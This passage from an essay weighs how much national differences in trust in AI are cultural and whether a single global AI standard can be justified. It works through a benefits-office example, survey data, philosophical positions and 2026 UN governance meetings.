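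An explanation of trust in AI based on a country's trust in people may therefore rest on a faulty ranking of countries. "AI" probably has a radius too, in that people differ in what they take it to include. One participant may picture a homework helper, another a camera that recognises faces, and a third the system that stopped her sister's benefits. Gillespie and colleagues reduced the problem by describing a particular use to most participants. Even so, people asked about "generative AI" in Shanghai and in Chicago would mostly have different products and companies in mind, and both groups could be judging the ones they know correctly.

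Researchers could handle this much as Delhey and colleagues did, by asking about specific systems alongside the general question. For the benefits office, they could ask people whether they would let software sort their application, whether they would want a caseworker to check the result, and whether they would appeal a refusal.

### How much of the gap is cultural?

Finland and Norway are both rich Nordic democracies with strong public institutions, but the share of people willing to trust AI was more than 25 percentage points higher in Norway. That difference exceeds the 18-point gap between emerging and advanced economies. Labels such as "Western" or "Nordic" can't explain it, because they apply to both countries. Gillespie and colleagues attribute Norway's high figure to AI training, use at work, confidence in the government's use of AI and awareness of the relevant laws.

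Kiss and Rosa-García found that controlling for democracy alone reduced the general gap in AI trust between emerging and advanced economies by 35% to 40%. When they also controlled for education, income and AI literacy, the gap became small or statistically insignificant. Taken at face value, these results leave hardly anything for culture to explain.

Controlling for these factors doesn't rule out culture as a cause, because culture can influence them. A tradition that prizes learning may lead more people to take AI courses, and respect for authority may make people think the laws are adequate. Any way of answering surveys that inflates reported trust also inflates self-rated AI literacy, so controlling for literacy may remove this bias along with the effect of a real cause. Controlling for individualism doesn't settle the matter either, because the individualism measure covers only one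 dimension of culture, lacks data for some countries and leaves out things like religion or a memory of official abuse.

If a gap had remained, it would also have reflected differences in who joins online panels, how frankly they answer and what was in the news that month, so it could not have been attributed to culture alone. So nobody can yet say what share of the gap in trust between countries is cultural. But the evidence counts against culture as the main explanation. The case for institutions and expected benefits is stronger, though it rests largely on correlations.

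Countries also differ less in what people say would earn their trust than in how much people trust AI now. Across the 47 countries, 83% said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if safeguards were in place, such as monitoring of its accuracy, a human who can overrule it and clarity about who is accountable. The figure ranged from 69% in Japan to 89% in Nigeria and Türkiye. It is easy to agree with a list of good things, and Japan's low figure may partly reflect a cautious response style. But Nigeria's high figure makes it unlikely that Nigerians trust AI because they don't care about safeguards.

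A better test of culture would hold institutions constant. Researchers could survey immigrants and natives in the same city, who have the same laws, newspapers and benefits office. If newcomers from India trusted AI more than their neighbours at first, but the difference faded over ten years, the cause would more likely be institutions and experience. If the difference persisted in their children, who had never dealt with Indian institutions, that would be stronger evidence for culture. Researchers would also have to account for emigrants often being younger, better educated and more willing to take risks than people who stay.

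## Can a single global standard be justified?

Countries could adopt the same rules for AI even if their people trust it to very different degrees. Whether they should depends on what the rules cover. A global standard might set how much people should trust AI, what makes an AI system trustworthy, or what evidence a developer must show before others rely on its system.

### Trust, trustworthiness or evidence?

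A worldwide standard for trust is hard to defend because the same product can deserve more trust in one place than in another. The benefits office's system gets half of the applications with handwritten payslips wrong, but only 2% of the rest. Its overall error rate is about 4% because few claimants send handwritten payslips. In a city where half of claimants did, the rate would be 26%. If people in both cities trusted the system equally, at least one group's trust would be unwarranted.

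Safeguards also differ between countries. Gillespie and colleagues found that 73% of people in India thought current rules and safeguards for AI were adequate, compared with 23% in New Zealand. People who think this also tend to trust AI more. The two countries have different laws, regulators and courts, so people in both could be judging their own safeguards correctly. If they are, people in one country could meet a shared target for trust only by misjudging their safeguards.

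A standard for trustworthiness concerns the system and the people who run it, so it can apply even where levels of trust differ. It might require the office to explain every refusal and reopen it on request, however much claimants trust the office. A standard for evidence demands less, requiring only that the vendor report how often its system misreads each type of document in each language claimants use. Each city would then decide whether the results justified replacing its current service.

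Even a standard for evidence involves some moral choices, since somebody has to decide which errors to count and which groups to compare. A vendor could report separate error rates for men and women without ever measuring them by caste. But governments need less agreement to require vendors to report error rates than to decide which rates are acceptable.

Opinion surveys can't settle whether either kind of standard is justified. Most people in a country may be mistaken if they think officials have no duty to give claimants reasons, as Metz says American majorities were about slavery. ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020) point out in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* that consensus on ethical principles doesn't make them well justified. Opinions are still useful evidence of how a rule would affect people and whether they would accept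 it.

### The case for a global standard

The office's vendor may train its model in one country and sell the same product to cities in thirty others. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues consider international agreement particularly important for AI developed in one region and used in another. They also warn that competition between states or companies could lead to too little investment in safety. A shared minimum standard would stop a vendor that tests its system on handwritten payslips from losing contracts to a cheaper rival that skips those tests.

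Weak local rules can also leave people unprotected, and some governments couldn't check compliance with stronger ones. Song Haitao, a member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, said in July 2026 that countries in the Global South generally lack capacity for technical evaluation, safety audits and standard-setting (Wang and Chen, 2026, *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*). A city without auditors can pass a strict law but not know whether its vendor obeys it. If other countries tested the vendor's system to a common standard, the city could use their results, provided the tests covered its languages and documents.

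Supporters of a global standard can also appeal to human rights, which belong to everyone under the Universal Declaration of 1948. The declaration includes housing in an adequate standard of living, so wrongly refusing someone housing support affects something it is meant to protect. In *Three challenges for a global AI ethics*, Coeckelbergh (2025) notes that many policy documents on AI refer to the declaration, and that UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics puts human rights, freedoms and dignity first. But rights alone don't settle every question about software. A right to housing, for example, doesn't determine whether the office should choose a readable set of rules or a more accurate model that nobody can explain. Canca (2019), in *AI & Global Governance*, regards replacing ethics with the Universal Declaration as a shortcut that doesn't solve the problem.

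In *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020), the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong warns that people who want to ignore an ethical demand can use the local culture as an excuse. They may say that the culture lacks the value in question, such as privacy, or that it has a conflicting value, such as approval of state intervention. For example, a housing minister might say that people in his country respect officials and don't expect reasons from them. He would be speaking for claimants who may disagree, and he would benefit from not having to give reasons, because explanations cost money and expose mistakes.

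Privacy in China shows why claims about a culture's values need evidence. In November 2019 the Chinese government banned 100 apps that failed to meet its privacy standards, and Chinese scholars had been writing about data privacy for years. Yet ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues describe a common Western belief that China has looser controls on personal data because its people value privacy less. The bans protected people from companies, so they are weak evidence about privacy from the state, but they do count against the simple claim that Chinese culture places no value on privacy.

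Wong also argues that a human rights approach to AI is incomplete unless it explains what role culture should play, and that it may not transfer easily to non-Western countries. A critic of global standards could add that outsiders make excuses too. For example, a vendor that has never tested its system on handwritten payslips has a motive to call typed ones the "international standard".

Public opinion gives some support to the case for global rules. International law was the most popular form of AI regulation in most of the countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed. Overall, 76% of respondents wanted international law, 71% wanted joint regulation by industry, government and existing regulators, 69% wanted regulation by government or existing regulators, and 64% wanted a dedicated AI regulator. Support for international law ranged from 60% to 86% across countries.

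Participants could endorse every option, so the survey doesn't show that they would prefer an international rule to a national one if the two conflicted. They also weren't asked what the international rules should contain, and 83% knew of no law or policy on AI in their own country. Still, a clear majority in every country surveyed wanted international rules, which is evidence against the claim that such rules appeal only to Western officials.

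### The case against

*Value pluralism* is the view that there are many genuine values and no single correct way to rank them when they conflict. One city might let its benefits office look up claimants' bank records so that they don't have to spend weeks collecting papers. Another might forbid this to protect claimants' privacy and accept slower decisions. A pluralist could say neither city has made a mistake. A detailed global rule would force one of them to adopt the other's priorities.

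Appealing to a value everybody accepts may not help. Coeckelbergh describes work by Rueda and colleagues, who object that dignity is too vague to guide AI ethics because people have invoked it both for and against care robots for the elderly. He also notes that cultures that put more weight on the community may not consider individual rights important.

Defenders of a global standard can reply that a pluralist doesn't have to accept every ranking of values. Refusing a family housing because the software mistakenly doubled its income serves neither privacy nor speed, and hiding the calculation from the family makes it worse. A standard could rule out such failures and leave real conflicts between values to each city. This reply is convincing for errors that are cheap to prevent, but weaker when a poor city must choose between funding an appeals tribunal and building more flats, because that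 conflict is real and the city didn't create it.

Decolonial critics object to the power relations behind global standards. They argue that inequalities from the colonial period persist in who designs technology, who supplies the data and who profits. Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac published an influential version of this critique in 2020. Oguine and colleagues cite them for the view that AI systems can reinforce or challenge existing structures of authority, and that universal principles risk overlooking how communities interpret values. The experts Oguine and colleagues interviewed complained of companies that collect data without meaningful consent and design systems elsewhere, without giving local people a chance to influence them.

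A global standard could make an AI system look respectable without addressing how its training data was obtained. Suppose a foreign vendor trains its model on payslips from poor cities, sells the system to those cities and obtains a certificate for accuracy and fairness. Everything on the certificate could be true, but it wouldn't cover whether the people whose payslips were used agreed to supply them or whether their cities got anything in return.

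Who writes a standard affects what it leaves out. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues counted 28 countries participating in the main international committee on AI standards in 2020, 22 of them in North America, Europe or East Asia. Their paper drew on a workshop of scholars from Britain, China and Japan, and they acknowledge that these scholars can't represent the full range of views even in their own regions. A claimant in Zambia could fairly ask why nobody familiar with Zambian payslips helped design the tests.

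A defender of a global standard can answer that unequal power is a reason to change who writes it. Without a standard, a large vendor drafts the contract and a small city signs it, so rejecting a standard would not end colonial power. This is a strong answer, but extra seats on a committee achieve little if the new members can't afford staff to read the drafts. Coeckelbergh suggests giving under-represented groups resources to take part, and training in ethics as well as technology.

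Governments can also agree on a principle's wording but disagree about its meaning, which produces the translation gaps that Oguine and colleagues describe. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues note that the Beijing AI Principles of 2019 overlap substantially with lists from elsewhere and include privacy, dignity, freedom and autonomy. But the researchers warn that countries may interpret such principles differently and disagree about which should take priority when they conflict. As a result, 150 governments might sign a treaty requiring "transparency" without changing how most benefits offices work.

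More exact wording would reduce this problem. Governments could require that "a refused claimant can find out which income figure the office used", which is much harder to reinterpret than "transparency". But some governments would then notice that they disagreed and refuse to sign the agreement.

### Agreement without shared foundations

Several philosophers and legal scholars have looked for ways to agree on rules without agreeing on all the beliefs behind them. The American philosopher John Rawls used the term *overlapping consensus* for agreement among people who support the same rule for different moral reasons. A rule that lets someone whose claim is refused have a person review her case could gain this kind of support. O'Neill could support it because it gives the claimant evidence about the office. An Ubuntu philosopher could see it as a first step towards repairing a relationship,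 and a Muslim official could support it because he must answer to God for what he holds in trust. These reasons can be found within each tradition, though many people raised in it may not hold them.

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor. Western philosophies and Buddhism differ greatly over whether humans have a special place in the cosmos, but both can support the same human rights norms.

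Wong objects that norms with such different justifications may become too "thin", losing their moral content. Another philosopher, Johnny Søraker, considers the related worry that the agreements may be fragile. He replies that a rule supported by several moral outlooks is more robust than a rule supported by only one. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues adopt this reply, but exclude cases where one culture uses practical arguments to impose its own values, or where the parties have hardly any moral reasons for agreeing.

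Both sides seem to be partly right. A rule that people support for several reasons is better able to survive if one of those reasons weakens, but different reasons lead to different interpretations of the rule. A clear letter may be enough if the second look is meant to give the claimant evidence, but somebody probably has to meet her if it is meant to repair a relationship. Rawls developed his idea for citizens of one democratic society, who have common courts to settle such questions, while governments that sign a global AI agreement may have no such courts.

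People who disagree about fundamentals can often agree on how to decide a particular case. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls these *incompletely theorised agreements*, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues report that he considers them central to how law works. To apply the idea, reviewers from ten countries could judge the same 200 anonymised refusals. They would presumably all reject the one that treated two weeks' wages as one week's, but they might split over whether an adult son's wages should count as household income. Vendors everywhere would have to get the unanimous cases right, and each city would settle the disputed ones.

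Such an exercise would also reveal disagreements hidden by shared words. But most of the unanimous cases would be easy. Judges extend old decisions to new cases by asking why the old ones were right, and Sunstein's agreements do not settle that question. The vendor would therefore have little guidance when an applicant sent a type of document that none of the reviewers had seen.

The American philosopher Michael Walzer distinguishes a thin morality that people share almost everywhere from the thick moralities of particular societies. Carnegie Council's *The Validity of a Cultural Approach to Human Rights* (1996) describes his "minimal universal code" as including freedom from arbitrary killing, slavery and genocide. Governments accused of such acts usually deny them rather than defend them as part of their culture. The article adds that even where rights are not universally agreed on, people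 often disagree about priorities rather than about what the rights contain.

Walzer's minimal code would support a worldwide ban on using AI to build biological weapons, but it would not easily yield a rule about refusal letters. The observation about denials is more useful for the benefits office. If a government hides a practice when challenged, instead of defending it, that is some evidence that it doesn't regard the practice as a local value. The Dutch tax authority blacked out parents' files, which is very unlikely to have been an expression of national culture. The test isn't conclusive, because officials may also hide a practice they believe in, to avoid criticism from abroad.

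Charles Ess, who writes on the ethics of information technology, defends *ethical pluralism*, in which people share a core value but put it into practice differently. For example, one office might explain a refusal in a letter and another through a trusted neighbour who visits the claimant, and both could be ways of being open with her. Ess is trying to avoid both the view that every practice is acceptable and the view that one set of rules fits everyone. His pluralism differs from an overlapping consensus, in which people share a rule but have different reasons for it.

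It is hard to tell when a local practice interprets the value and when it abandons it. A third office could post a list of refused applicants on its door and call that openness too. One possible test is whether the claimant could find the mistake in her income, which the neighbour and the letter could both allow but the list could not. The information technology scholar Rafael Capurro, who holds a similar view, would want people to work out such tests through dialogue, since he thinks no single culture is complete. Coeckelbergh finds this approach attractive but doubts that it can succeed while nationalism and war are destroying the openness that dialogue needs.

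As a fallback, Coeckelbergh suggests a minimal contract in the spirit of Thomas Hobbes, under which states would accept a few rules on AI because all of them would be worse off without any. Governments don't have to agree about morality to sign it, which makes it realistic for weapons and other shared dangers. It would do little for a refused claimant, because her loss doesn't threaten any foreign government and a poor country has little to bargain with on her behalf.

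ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues argue that countries can cooperate on some areas of AI while taking different approaches to others. They think misunderstanding causes more of the mistrust between countries than people often suppose. For example, Western writers have described China's social credit system as a single score for all 1.4 billion citizens, while scholars describe it as a number of separate schemes. They don't deny that countries disagree deeply about some things, such as the relationship between the individual and the state, or that there may be real reasons to worry about social credit.

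The precedents for cooperating in this way are mixed. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues cite the treaty banning nuclear weapons as an agreement that didn't require shared ethical foundations, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it, so it is poor evidence of what powerful countries will accept. They also cite efforts to protect the ozone layer, in which a network of experts helped coordinate national policies. These efforts are a better precedent for a standard of evidence, because governments with very different values could look at the same measurements.

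### Which rules could be the same everywhere?

For military AI, ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues favour international agreement, since one country's automated response could draw other countries into a war. They think healthcare may need regional standards because cultures can see its tradeoffs very differently. AI in a benefits office falls between these two cases. The office's decisions mostly affect local people and depend on local law, but its software may come from abroad and repeat the same errors in many cities.

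One way to divide the requirements would be:

| | Could be the same worldwide | Better decided locally |
|---|---|---|
| **Reliability** | Test the system on the documents and languages that claimants really use, and report the error rate for each | How many errors are acceptable, compared with the service people have now |
| **Transparency** | Tell the claimant which facts led to the refusal and whom to contact | Whether to do so by letter, by phone or in person, and how to phrase a refusal |
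| **Impartiality** | State the standard of fairness in advance and publish the results of testing it | Which error rates to equalise, whether to use quotas and how to count family income |
| **Accountability** | Give every refused claimant access to somebody with the time and power to correct the decision | Whether that is a tribunal, an ombudsman or another body, and how to compensate people |

Most of the worldwide requirements concern evidence and procedure, and they draw on several of the middle positions. People could support the second look for different moral reasons, as Rawls describes. They could also test whether an explanation worked, as Ess's pluralism seems to require. Informed people with decent motives still disagree about the questions in the local column.

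Some local choices need limits, or the excuse that Wong describes will return. If officials alone chose which groups to compare, a city with widespread caste discrimination could leave caste out. A worldwide rule could let claimants' organisations require a test for any group they have reason to think the system treats badly. The city would have to learn the result, but it would still decide what to do about it.

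A city might let a family or kin group appeal on a claimant's behalf, which fits views that define a person partly through her relationships. But the claimant also needs her own right to appeal, in case she has fled those relatives.

One could object that these requirements favour rich cities, which can pay for tests and appeals. A worldwide duty to test would therefore be fairer if it fell mainly on the vendor, which can spread the cost over many customers. The cost of appeals is harder to spread. A very poor city might have to use a caseworker from another district to hear appeals instead of a tribunal, which the table permits. If it can't afford even that, it probably shouldn't automate refusals.

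### What have governments agreed?

The UN has created a forum for discussing such rules but hasn't agreed on any that bind developers. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity, according to IT-Online. Its preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, covers seven areas, including human rights and the reliability of AI.

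The UN's AI panel gives governments shared evidence but doesn't impose requirements. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) describes the panel's warning that policymakers need evidence to govern AI well, but that it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear. This is a reason to make developers show evidence before release instead of waiting for others to prove harm. The panel also has to keep the confidence of both scientists and governments. Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) argues that scientists need freedom from political influence, while governments need assessments that account for political realities.

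The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The 18-page summary by its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, came out on 8 September. It records the discussion and creates no legal duties.

*UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page by the UN's office for digital technologies (ODET), reports that the co-chairs observed four areas of "emerging convergence". The first is the promise of AI for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access. The second is the persistent gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions that affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI. It is easier to agree that these gaps exist than to agree on who should pay to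 close them.

*Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, reports that participants were divided over human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law. The joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, didn't mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and Japan and Türkiye didn't mention human rights either. The recurring theme was universal access to AI and the capacity to govern it.

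A country that leaves human rights out of a statement may still support them. Japan has endorsed the OECD principles, which include human rights. Uruguay belongs to the Group of 77 and emphasised human rights in its own statement, so the group's statement doesn't show what each member thinks. CADE also lists the protection of human rights among the recurring themes in the co-chairs' summary. The countries may disagree less about whether these rights exist than about whether they should be the basis of AI rules.

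Other meetings have not filled the gap. The summit series that began in the United Kingdom and continued in South Korea, France and, in 2026, India has produced political declarations, not treaties. China held its own high-level meeting on global AI governance in Shanghai from 17 to 20 July 2026, with leaders from Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand among the guests (Jiemian, *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, 2026). Brookings titled a 2026 briefing *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

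The more concrete proposals of 2026 were about gathering evidence on AI and preventing a few shared dangers. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports on a Security Council meeting on 23 September. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for common standards for measuring what AI systems can do and assessing their risks. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and systems for evaluating advanced AI.

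These were proposals by experts and executives, not decisions by the Council. Altman and Amodei also run companies that would have to meet the standards, so they have an interest in what the standards measure. Tests of the most advanced models for catastrophic risks wouldn't show whether a benefits office's system can read handwriting. Common definitions and reporting would still be useful in both cases. For example, a benefits office could learn that the same software had already misread payslips in another country.

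The second Global Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) expects the co-chairs to work towards common understandings on priorities, and notes that including every country gives the process legitimacy but makes agreement harder. A group of cities could put the same testing requirements in their contracts without waiting for the result, and a vendor that wanted their business would have to meet those requirements in each city's country.
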